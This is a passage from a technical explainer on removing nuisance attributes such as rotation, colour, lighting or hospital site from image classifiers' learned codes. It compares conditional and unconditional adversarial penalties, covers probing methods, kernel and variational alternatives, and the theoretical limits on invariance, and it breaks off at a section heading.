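Funke and colleagues tested their method on pairs of handwritten digits side by side. Each digit was a 3 or an 8, and the two usually matched in training. The classifier had to name both, so each digit acted as a nuisance for the other. Grey patches covered parts of the digits, making some ambiguous. An ordinary classifier can use a clear 3 on the left to guess that a half-hidden digit on the right is also a 3.

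This guess is usually wrong when the test images pair 3s with 8s. Accuracy then fell both without a penalty and with full independence, while conditional independence kept it much steadier across occlusion levels. This is stronger evidence than the paper's simulated classification task with up to ten attributes, because there the researchers used the known ideal solution instead of training the conditional model. They confirmed that an adversary could not beat chance against that solution.

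The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers selected training images so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not, which gave a correlation of 0.8 between gender and smiling. The table shows the error rate for each group on new images with the same correlation.

| Group | No penalty | Full independence | Conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
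| Women not smiling (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Men smiling (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Women smiling (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Men not smiling (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The conditional penalty roughly halved the error on men who were not smiling, from 49% to 25%, but roughly doubled the error on the common groups. Full independence did best on smiling women, but its error rate on the common groups was about one in four.

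The value of the conditional penalty depends on how often the rare combinations will occur. The penalty lowers the average error from 23% to 16% if all four groups are equally common, but raises it from about 8% to 10% with the training mixture, in which nine images in ten come from the common groups. By these figures, it lowers the average error only when the rare combinations make up more than about 19% of the images. A team that judges a classifier by its worst-case accuracy would prefer the penalty in either case.

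The encoder was a small three-layer network, so these error rates are weak evidence of what a modern classifier would achieve. The comparison among the three penalties is more informative because all three used the same encoder.

### What the method requires

The shuffling step works only for attributes with discrete values. A batch may contain twenty images of the digit 3, but it is unlikely to contain two faces lit from exactly the same angle. An engineer could group the angles into ranges, but lighting would still vary within each range, and the codes could share information about that variation.

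The method also needs labels for both the nuisance and the class, though not for every image. Shuffling the 3s requires only a way to identify which images are 3s. In another CelebA test, Funke and colleagues reduced the labels for each attribute from 10,260 to as few as 513, and the conditional penalty still gave the best accuracy of the three when the correlation changed.

Someone must also decide in advance which correlation to distrust. Smiling is correlated with being male in the training images, but those images do not show whether this will hold elsewhere. If the correlation is stable, ignoring it only lowers accuracy, as the first column of the regression table shows.

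The penalty requires one shuffle for every attribute value, so its computation grows in proportion to the total number of values across all attributes. With ten digits and five colours, each step requires 15 shuffles, whereas full independence requires one. Funke and colleagues prove that the conditions recover the right separation for linear problems with Gaussian distributions, but rely on experiments for all other cases.

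### Why an unconditional penalty can still help

An earlier study seems to contradict the case against full independence. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave each of the ten digits its own average colour in training and coloured the test digits at random. They used an adversary with gradient reversal to penalise all information about colour in the features. They made the colour labels from the images by shrinking them and reducing each colour channel to eight levels of brightness.

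The plain baseline often predicted the digit that usually had the test image's colour in training. For instance, it confused 1s and 3s, which had similar shades of blue-green. The penalised network was more accurate than the baseline at every correlation strength tested, and usually slightly more accurate than a network trained and tested on grey digits.

By the proposition, this should not be possible if all the colour information is removed. Colour alone was enough to identify the digits in the training set, so features with no information about colour could have held almost none about the digit. Most likely, the features were still far from independent of colour when training ended. The label loss would have kept information about the digit in the features, while the adversary removed some of the colour information that was least needed to predict it. If so, the result depends on the weight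 of the penalty, and a stronger adversary or a larger weight could make the classifier worse.

Kim and colleagues found similar gains on photographs. They trained networks on only bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. The plain baseline was 75.0% accurate, gradient reversal alone reached 83.6%, and the full method, which adds a term that makes the adversary's predictions uncertain, reached 90.3%. The training set contained no dark dogs or bright cats, so a conditional penalty on brightness would have had no effect. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped them recognise dogs and cats by shape.

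The gain was smaller on faces. A network that learned gender from young women and older men was 59.9% accurate on older women and young men, and the penalty raised this to 68.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that removing the nuisance helps less here because the effects of age and gender on a face are related, whereas a digit's colour is unrelated to its shape.

### Conditional methods in 2025 and 2026

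Full independence remains a common aim, and Müller and Berens describe it as typical of methods that split the code in medical imaging. *CLEAR* (2025) describes an adversary that compares real pairs of style and content codes with pairs shuffled across the whole batch. *CAD-VAE* (2025) instead adds a third code for whatever the label and the nuisance have in common. Its penalty applies only to information shared beyond that third code, so it does not penalize the correlation itself.

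Kavak and colleagues give a causal argument for conditioning on the label. In many tasks the label affects the image, as when the choice of a digit determines the strokes. They prove that, in this setting, a classifier does not rely on the nuisance as a shortcut if its predictions are independent of the nuisance among images with the same true label. The proof assumes that every nuisance linking the image to the label has been recorded.

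Replacing the adversary with conditional distance correlation also removes the restriction to discrete labels and nuisances. This statistic measures whether images with similar predictions tend to have similar nuisance values. For each image, it gives more weight to other images with similar labels, so both the label and the nuisance can vary continuously.

Across the three image classification tasks, DISCO improved most on an unconditional adversary where the nuisance was continuous. In recognising pose from photographs of faces, with the direction of the light as the nuisance, the plain baseline was 60.7% accurate, the adversary 69.2% and the better version of DISCO 80.4%. On photographs of water and land birds, with the background as a two-valued nuisance, the accuracies were 73.0%, 84.5% and 87.4%.

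These comparisons changed both the statistic and the conditioning, so they do not isolate the value of conditioning. Another conditional penalty in the same study, HSCIC, did worse than the unconditional adversary on some datasets. With skin tone as the nuisance, accuracy at predicting the labelled sex of a face was 74.8% for HSCIC, 84.6% for the adversary and 74.4% for the plain baseline.

Conditioning on the label can also be too coarse. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, trained classifiers to tell odd digits from even ones, using training data in which 90% of the 3s had one colour and 90% of the 9s had the other. Both digits are odd, so colour and digit remain strongly correlated after conditioning on the label. Funke and colleagues' argument against full independence therefore applies among the odd digits too,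 where forcing the codes to be independent removes information that distinguishes 3s from 9s. The classifier needs that information because it has to recognise individual digits to know which are odd.

When the test images reversed the colours, Funke and colleagues' conditional method was only 58.5% accurate and an unconditional adversary 58.3%, compared with 79.2% for the plain baseline. Even with the training colours, the conditional method reached only 70.9%, while the baseline reached 95.4%. Hu and Chen designed this test to expose the weakness, so it does not show how often the problem arises in practice. But many labels cover several subtypes, each of which may have its own usual background or lighting.

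Their own method groups the task codes within each label into clusters, shuffles codes within each cluster, and revises the clusters as training proceeds. It reached 85.2% on the reversed colours. On photographs of working and pet dogs, where some breeds appeared indoors more often than others, it reached 68.3%, against 55.6% for the baseline and 53.0% for conditioning on the label alone. It still needs a nuisance label for each image, and it and Funke and colleagues' method were the slowest to train of the methods compared. A team that already knows the subtypes, such as the breed of each dog, can condition on them directly instead of clustering.

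## Training the adversary and checking what it removed

Adversarial training can go wrong while every loss looks healthy. The adversary may do no better than guessing and the label loss may stay low, yet the code may still contain the nuisance. Such failures are easier to find if a team adds the parts of the model one at a time and compares each version with the last:

1. Train the plain baseline. Measure its label accuracy on familiar nuisance values and on some held out for tuning, and probe its code for the nuisance.
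2. For a two-code method, add the nuisance code and the decoder with a very low reconstruction weight. Raise the weight for as long as label accuracy on validation images improves.
3. Add the adversary, but block its gradient from the encoder at first. An adversary that predicts the nuisance should do about as well as the probe did. If it doesn't, it is too small or the software has a bug.
4. Let the gradient through and raise the adversary's weight in steps, for example tenfold at a time.
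5. Freeze the encoder and probe the code again.
6. Test the chosen model once, on nuisance values that played no part in training or tuning.

If the baseline already handles the tuning values well, the team can stop after the first step. The second step follows the advice of Jaiswal and colleagues, who also tested the stages of their two-code method separately. On faces, adding the decoder cut a probe's accuracy at recovering the lighting from 60% to 28%, and adding the adversaries cut it only a little further, to 24%. On chairs, where the nuisance was the viewing angle, the adversaries contributed more than the decoder. A team that trains only the full model can't tell which part is helping.

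### How often to update the adversary

In the simplest form of gradient reversal, every network updates once per training step. The 2018 two-code method updates its adversaries five times for each update of the encoder, predictor and decoder, and the 2020 forgetting method does so ten times. The software holds the adversaries fixed while the other networks train, and vice versa.

Jaiswal and colleagues write that the adversaries would ideally train to convergence before every encoder update, but this would take too long. A few updates can be enough because the adversaries resume from their previous parameters and the encoder changes only slightly in between. Five and ten updates worked on the paper's datasets, but harder data may need more.

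A lagging adversary is a problem because its loss has two parts. If it outputs probabilities *r(s | e)* and the true ones are *p(s | e)*, then

L_adv = *H(s | e)* + E[KL(*p(s | e)* ‖ *r(s | e)*)].

The adversary's loss is the sum of the real uncertainty about the nuisance given the code and a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between the adversary's prediction and the nuisance's true distribution given the code, and is zero when they agree. The encoder is supposed to raise the uncertainty, but it can raise the loss just as well by changing the code faster than the adversary can follow, which increases the mismatch. Moyer and colleagues trace some failures of adversarial training to this mismatch.

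For example, one entry of the code might be +1 for tilted digits and −1 for upright ones, with the two equally common. An adversary that gives the right answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits. If the encoder swaps the signs, the loss rises to 3.32 bits, although the entry still reveals the tilt perfectly. Once the adversary has relearned the rule, the encoder can swap the signs back. An adversary that always guessed 50% would have a loss of 1 bit, which is *H(s)* in this example, so a loss that stays above *H(s)* is a sign that the adversary needs more updates.

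*Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) warns, however, that a fully trained adversary can leave the encoder with gradients too small to learn from. This happens when the adversary predicts every answer with near certainty, which is a different problem from a lagging adversary pushing the encoder in the wrong direction.

### Gradient reversal or random targets

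Gradient reversal also trains the encoder to keep raising the adversary's loss beyond the level of guessing. With five equally common angles, the adversary's loss is 2.32 bits when it guesses uniformly, but 6.64 bits when it assigns the correct angle a probability of 1%. The encoder therefore gains most by making the adversary confidently wrong, even if the code still contains the angle.

The random targets described earlier remove this incentive. In the forgetting method, Jaiswal and colleagues draw them from the nuisance labels according to their frequencies *q* in the training set. The encoder's side then minimises an average loss of *H(q)* + KL(*q* ‖ *r*), where *r* is the adversary's output. This loss is lowest when the adversary outputs *q* for every image.

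The difference is visible in the gradient. The adversary computes a score for each angle, then converts the scores to probabilities. The table shows how strongly, on average, the gradient pushes down the correct angle's score when there are five equally common angles and the adversary's weight is 1.

| Adversary's probability for the correct angle | Push from gradient reversal | Push from random targets |
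|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.799 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | −0.19 (upward) |

Training the encoder with random targets changes it strongly when the adversary is nearly certain of the correct angle, and reduces the adversary's confidence when it is confidently wrong. Gradient reversal changes the encoder only weakly in the first case and makes the adversary more confident in its wrong answer in the second. When the adversary gives each angle a 20% probability, the updates from gradient reversal cancel only on average, across images with similar codes but different angles.

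*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) describes a related method, MaxEnt-ARL, which trains the encoder to make the adversary's prediction as uncertain as possible. When all nuisance values are equally common, this has the same goal as training with random targets. When 80% of the digits are upright, the adversary should give "upright" a probability of 80% rather than 50%, so it is better to draw targets from the real frequencies.

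Neither approach prevents the encoder from retaining the angle in a form the current adversary can't decode. Jaiswal and colleagues introduced random targets along with other changes, so their results don't show how much the targets contributed. Gradient reversal is simpler to set up, but if its losses keep swinging, random targets are worth trying.

### Why the adversary's accuracy is not enough

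The best-known demonstration comes from text. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of Twitter messages and used gradient reversal to remove information about the writer's race. The dataset's creators had estimated race from location and wording. The data contained two racial groups in equal numbers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

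After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on messages the encoder had never processed. Its task was easier than the adversary's because the codes no longer changed during training. Without any adversary, the figure was 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed only part of the information.

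New classifiers trained on 90% of the training set and tested on the rest still predicted the personal attribute correctly 58% to 64% of the time, across four pairs of task and attribute. So the encoder hadn't simply memorised how to hide race in its training messages.

Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Widening the adversary didn't reduce leakage on the sentiment task, and raising its weight to 5 made sentiment predictions no better than guessing. Using five adversaries with different random starting points lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn the main task.

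*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found a similar problem. The adversary's predictions became less and less correlated with the unwanted attributes during training, but a simple classifier trained afterwards still recovered much of the information about those attributes.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tried to remove the patient's sex from the codes of chest X-rays. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random man's image above a random woman's, so guessing gives 0.5. After gradient reversal, the probes still scored about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the plain baseline. The leakage persisted across eight adversary weights and five random starting points. The gaps in predictions between men and women sometimes shrank anyway,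 so a smaller gap doesn't prove that sex was removed.

### How to probe a code

To probe a code, a team freezes the encoder, computes codes for labelled images, and trains new classifiers, called probes, to predict the nuisance from those codes. It should test the probes on images that neither they nor the encoder trained on. The team can start with logistic regression, which finds only linear patterns, and then try networks with one, two and three hidden layers. It should report the result of the most accurate probe.

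A linear probe can miss nearly all the information that remains in a code. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applied LEACE, a method that deletes linearly readable information, to codes of celebrity photographs. On new images, a linear classifier recovered the deleted attributes with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. The best probe can also depend on the attribute. For face codes in *TEMPER* (2026), a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered gender best, and a neural network recovered ethnicity best.

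The probe's loss is more informative than its accuracy. On test images, *H(s)* minus the loss estimates a lower bound on the information the code holds about *s*. If a probe for five equally common angles has a loss of 2.0 bits, the code holds at least about 0.3 bits about the angle, and a better probe might reveal more.

Several controls help to interpret the result:

- The images should have the same mix of classes at every nuisance value. Otherwise the probe can predict the nuisance from the class. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) balanced the types of blood cell across four scanners and also probed within one cell type at a time. The probes still identified the scanner at least 99% of the time.
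- The same study trained probes on shuffled scanner labels, which should give chance accuracy. A higher score would suggest a mistake in the test.
- *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) ran its probes on an untrained network and on the raw brain scans as well. This shows how much of the nuisance a probe can read before any training has taken place.

Because of sampling error, a probe that only guesses can score above or below chance, usually between 17.5% and 22.5% with 1,000 test images and five equal groups. Parikh and colleagues therefore required the upper confidence limit of the AUROC to be at most 0.55. When they probed the classifier's final scores within each diagnosis, the average AUROC was about 0.51 for both fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. The fluid task passed, with upper limits of up to 0.545, but the enlarged heart task failed, with limits of about 0.56.

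A code can also pass for the wrong reasons. In the same study, a model with a constant output passed easily because that output contained no information about either the patient's sex or the diagnosis. Some encoders that add random noise passed when the probe received one noisy code per image, but failed when it received the average, noise-free code. The test should therefore also measure label accuracy and probe the noise-free code.

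A probe that finds leakage doesn't show that the predictor uses it. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) found that some methods improved worst-case accuracy while the unwanted attribute stayed about as readable as in the plain baseline. For a team that cares only about robustness, accuracy on held-out nuisance values matters more than whether a probe finds leakage.

### Choosing settings without using the test nuisance

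Any choice a team makes by looking at the test nuisance makes the result look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that are all truly 85% accurate at 65 degrees, and chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will score about 86.9% on average. That false gain is more than half of the three-point gain from exclusion in the 2018 digit experiments. Using the test nuisance to decide when to stop training has the same effect.

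The remedy is to hold out two sets of nuisance values, one for tuning and one for testing. For the digits, a team could train at angles up to 45 degrees, tune at 55 and test at 65. If it expects the link between colour and label to change, it could tune on images with random colours and test on images with reversed ones. If it expects new kinds of nuisance, it could tune on blur and test on stroke thickness.

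*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) describes leaving out one source at a time as the standard test for images from several hospitals or cameras. Tuning requires leaving out a second source. With four hospitals, there are 12 ways to choose one for testing and another for tuning, so training from three random starting points takes 36 runs per setting. Fixing one tuning hospital for each test hospital reduces this to 12 runs.

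Choosing the adversary weight by accuracy on ordinary validation images, which have familiar nuisance values, tends to select a weight of zero, while using the probe alone tends to produce an empty code. A reasonable rule is to set a minimum for ordinary accuracy and then, among the settings that meet it, choose the one with the best label accuracy on the tuning nuisance. Parikh and colleagues used a similar rule for one method, considering only versions that kept at least 90% of the baseline's diagnostic AUROC and choosing the one whose codes differed least between the sexes.

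In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) held out whole hospitals and chose each classifier using images from its training hospital. But target data still entered the process, because they set the adversary's weight partly by performance on validation images from the target hospitals. A team preparing for an unknown hospital would not have those images.

Their results also show why one run is not enough. With gradient reversal, a linear probe's accuracy at distinguishing two hospitals fell from 98.9% to 85.0%. On X-rays from a third source, the average AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.78 to 0.72, and its standard deviation across three runs rose from 0.02 to 0.10. With that much variation, a single run could have suggested either a gain or a large loss.

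A team with images from only one source can hold out groups within it, such as images from particular cameras, dates or operators. It can also alter the images with a program, training on mild changes in brightness, tuning on stronger ones and testing on a different change, such as blur. Testing on altered images measures robustness only to the changes the program makes. If possible, the team should also collect a small labelled set under real new conditions and test on it once, after fixing every setting.

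### Symptoms and remedies

The table lists common problems in a two-code model. The problems in the second, third and fourth rows can have more than one cause at once, so it helps to change one setting at a time.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The nuisance code is empty: probes find no nuisance in it, and images redrawn from it all look alike | The decoder gets everything from the task code because the noise is missing or too weak, or the reconstruction weight is too low | Add more noise to the task code, then raise the reconstruction weight |
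| A probe can read the label from the nuisance code | The reconstruction weight is too high, the adversary that reads the nuisance code is too weak, or label and nuisance are correlated | Lower the reconstruction weight or update that adversary more often. If the two are correlated, probe within each nuisance value |
| The losses oscillate | The adversary lags behind the encoder, its weight is too high, or gradient reversal is making it confidently wrong | Update the adversary more often, raise its weight gradually, or switch to random targets |
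| Accuracy on familiar nuisance values falls | The adversary or reconstruction weight is too high, or the penalty is removing label information that is correlated with the nuisance | Lower the weights one at a time, or use a penalty within each label |
| The probe is clean but accuracy on held-out nuisance values is poor | The probe is too weak, the encoder doesn't remove the new values, or another nuisance causes the errors | Use stronger probes, probe codes of the held-out images, and add more varied nuisance values to training |

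### Penalties without an adversary

Some penalties measure leakage with a fixed formula, so there is no second network to keep up to date. The most common is a kernel distance called maximum mean discrepancy. For two groups of images, such as those with thick and thin strokes, it is

MMD² = E[*k(a, a′)*] + E[*k(b, b′)*] − 2E[*k(a, b)*],

where *a* and *a′* are codes from the first group, *b* and *b′* are codes from the second, and *k* measures how similar two codes are. If the codes are on average as similar between groups as within them, the distance is zero.

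This distance can detect the stroke leak that squared error misses in the earlier example, where one entry of the task code was +1 or −1 for thick strokes and 0 for thin ones. With *k(a, b)* = exp(−(*a* − *b*)²), the average similarity is 0.51 among thick strokes, 1 among thin ones and 0.37 between the groups. This makes MMD² about 0.77, so training would penalise the leak.

The result depends on how quickly *k* falls with distance, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate. Parikh and colleagues tried five versions of this penalty on chest X-rays in a one-run comparison. The five versions lowered the probe's AUROC for the patient's sex from 0.96 to between 0.51 and 0.65, and the diagnostic AUROC from 0.84 to between 0.80 and 0.82. Only the version with a two-number code met their standard for removal.

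Some of that effect may come from the small code. With compact extra layers trained only to predict the diagnosis, and no penalty on sex, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.80 while the diagnostic AUROC stayed at 0.83. A smaller code is therefore an easy baseline to try before adding any penalty. These experiments measured removal but did not test accuracy under new conditions.

Moyer and colleagues use a variational bound, which is a limit that a trained network helps to calculate. The encoder computes the code *e* from the image alone, so

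*I(e; s) = I(e; x) − I(e; x | s)*.

They then train a decoder to redraw the image from the code and the nuisance label. If L_dec is its average −log probability of the true image, then

*I(e; s) ≤ I(e; x)* + L_dec − *H(x | s)*.

The training data fix the last term, so training can ignore it. The full objective is to minimise

L_label + (κ + λ) · *I(e; x)* + λ · L_dec,

where κ is the weight on general compression and λ is the weight on removing the nuisance. Because the decoder already receives the angle of a tilted 7, storing it in the code as well would only raise *I(e; x)*, so training removes it.

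This bound errs in the safer direction, because a poor decoder makes the leakage look larger than it is, whereas a poor adversary makes it look smaller. But *H(x | s)* is unknown for real images, so training can lower the bound without showing how many bits remain. Training also requires an approximation of *I(e; x)*, which Moyer and colleagues compute by comparing every pair of codes in a batch. The learned codes therefore still need to be probed for information about *s*.

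Moyer and colleagues tested the method on the census records described earlier, where 67.5% of people belong to the larger group. A new classifier identified a person's group 77.6% of the time from their code and 88.8% of the time from an adversarially trained code, though the two codes gave similar label accuracy. They also tested the Variational Fair Autoencoder, which uses a kernel distance. With logistic regression, they could reproduce the low leakage published for it, but a deeper classifier identified the group 88.2% of the time.

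The variational bound's advantage over an adversary is less clear on images. In tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, it left about as much angle information in the codes of rotated digits as gradient reversal did. On faces, it removed more of the lighting information, but accuracy at identifying people was 82%, compared with 89% for gradient reversal.

A kernel distance is the safer choice when the nuisance has a few labelled values, the code is small, and batches contain many images of each value. It is also easier to reproduce for a team that can do only a few training runs. The variational bound suits a team that already trains a decoder and has nuisance labels. An adversary is more useful when the nuisance has many values or the code is too large for a simple similarity measure, if the team has time to tune it and probe the result.

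## Why removal on training images may not carry over to new ones

The penalties described so far, whether they use an adversary, a kernel distance or a decoder, depend only on the codes of training images, so they constrain the encoder only on those images. Two encoders that give identical codes for all the training images have identical losses, even if their codes for other images are completely different.

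### A leak that appears only at new angles

Suppose a team trains on digits rotated by 0, ±22.5 and ±45 degrees. One entry of the task code is 5 for every 7 and −5 for every 1, and the predictor answers "7" when the entry is positive. Let *t* be the angle divided by 22.5, so that the training angles are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and suppose the encoder adds this term to the entry:

*t*(*t*² − 1)(*t*² − 4).

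One factor is zero at each training angle, so the term vanishes there.

| Angle | Added term | Entry for a 7 | Entry for a 1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, ±22.5, ±45 | 0 | 5 | −5 | None |
| 37 | −3.6 | 1.4 | −8.6 | None |
| 55 | 24 | 29 | 19 | Every 1 becomes a 7 |
| −55 | −24 | −19 | −29 | Every 7 becomes a 1 |
| 65 | 92 | 97 | 87 | Every 1 becomes a 7 |

No adversary can detect this term during training, and neither can a probe that uses new digits at the same five angles. Between the training angles, the term never exceeds 3.6 in size, so the classifier still classifies both digits correctly, but beyond 45 degrees the term soon outweighs the digit's identity.

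The polynomial is artificial, but a much simpler function has the same effect. Many image networks use units that output max(0, *x*), and two of these can compute max(0, *t* − 2) + max(0, −*t* − 2), which is zero for angles up to 45 degrees in either direction and rises beyond that. Even training on every angle in that range would not reveal this function, though it would reveal the polynomial.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a related result for a method without an adversary. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a way to learn features for which the same predictor is best in every training environment, such as each hospital or each rotation angle. In the linear case, IRM finds the right features if there are more training environments than nuisance dimensions. With fewer environments, a classifier that uses only nuisance features can have a lower training loss than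 the best invariant one. In the nonlinear case, IRM fails unless the training environments roughly cover the possible ones. In an environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor in the paper's analysis gives the same answers as the plain baseline on nearly all images.

### What would make removal carry over

Something other than the penalty, such as smoothness, has to limit the encoder's behaviour on new images. If the entry in the example could change by at most 0.1 per degree of rotation, it could shift by at most 1 between 45 and 55 degrees and by at most 2 between 45 and 65, which is too little to overcome a margin of 5.

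The limit on the slope has to hold everywhere, though. Penalizing the slope only at the training images would discourage the polynomial, which is steep at 45 degrees, but not its square, which has zero value and zero slope at all five training angles and reaches about 577 at 55 degrees. Limits on the network's weights do bound the slope for every possible image, but tight limits also make it harder to separate digits that look alike.

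The architecture can rule out such terms for a known transformation. For example, a network could average its codes over copies of the image rotated in small steps through the full circle. The averaged code would hardly depend on the image's original angle, but it would also make 6s and 9s hard to tell apart.

The remaining option is to train on more varied images. If the training angles are closely spaced, a smooth encoder's output can't change much between them, and a wider range can include 65 degrees. An encoder trained to ignore twenty kinds of nuisance might plausibly ignore a new kind too, but the penalty doesn't guarantee it.

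Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, works out when a smoothness penalty is enough in a simple linear model. The penalty measures how far the code moves when the image changes slightly in chosen directions. A nuisance also moves the image in certain directions, and the penalty covers the nuisance if it includes all of them. If *D*₀ is the squared movement of the code without a penalty, λ is the penalty's weight and *c* is its strength in each direction, a penalty spread evenly over all directions reduces the movement to

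*D*₀ / (1 + 2λ*c*)².

When λ*c* = 1, the movement is a ninth of *D*₀. If the penalty does not cover the nuisance's direction, the movement stays at *D*₀ however large λ becomes. Rajput therefore recommends the even penalty as the default when the future nuisance is unknown, and a targeted penalty when its directions are known. One simple way to apply the even penalty is to add random noise to the training images.

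In one demonstration, Rajput disturbed clothing pictures along 16 directions. Accuracy was 39.9% without protection and 75.8% when the network discarded exactly those directions. Spreading the removal evenly gave 65.5%, and aiming it at the wrong directions gave 44.1%. This tested the effect of covering the disturbed directions when they are known in advance. A trainable penalty on the right directions reached 64.6%, against 44.0% for its own baseline. Across seven application areas, at least one penalty of this family improved on plain training for each of the 15 main measurements, but the type of penalty varied from task to task.

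The proof covers only linear models and changes that don't depend on the image. It excludes rotation, because tilting a 7 changes different pixels from tilting a 1. The result is most useful for new kinds of nuisance, which a targeted penalty may not cover.

Targeting also requires a reliable estimate of the nuisance's directions. A follow-up paper, *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (Rajput, 2026), divides the uncertainty of the estimate by the gap in strength between the main nuisance directions and the rest. The penalty targets the estimated directions when this ratio is small and is spread evenly when it is large. Always removing the estimated directions helped in all six settings tested on clothing pictures rotated by up to 15 degrees, but it hurt in all six on codes of motion-sensor recordings, because the nuisance and the activity to be recognised shared directions. The ratio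 measures only statistical uncertainty, so it cannot be used to detect whether the nuisance will behave differently after training.

### What images and labels leave undetermined

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that methods trained on images alone can't determine which part of a code holds which factor, even with unlimited training images. For any two or more independent factors *z* with a probability density, such as tilt and stroke thickness, there are infinitely many reversible functions *f* for which every entry of *f(z)* depends on every factor, yet *f(z)* has exactly the same distribution as *z*.

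The earlier example mixed slant and colour, which followed bell curves, by taking their scaled sum and difference. The general proof converts each factor to a bell-curve score, mixes the scores, and converts them back. For instance, a digit at the 84th percentile for tilt and the 50th for thickness has scores of 1 and 0. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are both 0.71, which puts both mixed values at the 76th percentile. If only the tilt drops to the 50th percentile, both mixed values drop to the 50th as well. A decoder that undoes the mixing produces the same images as before, so we cannot tell from the images which description is true.

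Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Settings chosen using one dataset and metric did at least as well as random settings only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and metric. Without labels for the factors, they found no reliable way to identify the models that separated the factors well.

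Part of the theorem does not apply when class labels are available, because a task code that mixes digit and tilt usually predicts the label worse. Zhu and colleagues still argue that several earlier methods lacked the supervision they needed. But three of the four methods they list use nuisance labels, and the theorem covers only learning from images alone. The fourth, the 2018 two-code method, uses only class labels.

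Even with a perfect task code, the nuisance code can be ambiguous. Suppose left and right tilts are equally common, and the nuisance code stores the tilt of a 7 as it is but reverses the sign for a 1. The nuisance code is still independent of the digit, and the decoder can undo the reversal because the task code identifies the digit. All the losses are unchanged. This doesn't affect a classifier that reads only the task code, but a team that created a training image by combining the task code of a 7 with the nuisance code of a left-leaning 1 would get a 7 that leans right instead of left.

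### When invariance itself causes errors

Matching codes can still lead to errors under new conditions. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example where each "image" is a single number. In the source data, the numbers lie between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. In the target data, they lie between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either dataset.

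If the encoder adds 1 to the source numbers and subtracts 1 from the target numbers, both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no adversary can distinguish them. But an encoded number above 0.5 has the label 1 if it came from the source and 0 if it came from the target, and below 0.5 these labels are reversed. A predictor with no source errors therefore gets every target example wrong.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the sum of three quantities: the source error, the distance between the source and target inputs to the predictor, and the disagreement between the source and target labelling rules. Domain-adversarial training reduces only the source error and the distance. Measuring the disagreement requires target labels. If a nuisance first appears after training, the team building the classifier cannot measure the distance during training either.

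Their lower bound concerns class proportions. If the codes have the same distribution in both sets, the predictor gives each answer equally often in both. Suppose half of the source digits and 90% of the target digits are 3s, and the rest are 8s. A predictor that answers "3" half the time can be perfect on the source, but it must get at least 40% of the target wrong. Any other frequency also gives two error rates that sum to at least 40%. The general theorem for two classes is

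*ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_E)²*,

where *ε_S* and *ε_T* are the source and target error rates, *d_Y* is the distance between the class proportions, and *d_E* is the distance between the distributions of codes. It applies when *d_Y* is at least as large as *d_E*. The distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example with 3s and 8s, the theorem guarantees a total error of only about 7%, so it is a loose bound, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Separate encoders for the two sets don't avoid it.

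*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that learning invariant features while minimising source error is "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. This criticism is fair for methods that match codes to unlabelled target images, but it applies less when the classes are balanced across the training nuisances. If a new hospital has more patients with pneumonia, the codes for its images should have a different overall distribution. Both balanced training and the within-label penalties covered earlier allow this difference.

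Zhao and colleagues ran gradient reversal on four pairings of three collections of digit images whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept rising. A team would need labelled target images to see the peak. The pattern fits the theory, though matching codes to the wrong class could also produce it.

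Invariance is also not always the best goal. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove that a predictor based on invariant features has the best worst-case performance if every possible environment has a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the image adds no information about the label beyond those features. For a photograph of a dog on grass, this could be the same dog in the same light before a blank studio screen. If the classifier will only ever see animals in their natural habitats, no such version exists, and ignoring the background discards useful evidence. If the possible environments include total darkness, the animal's appearance is no longer an invariant feature.

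### Removing too much

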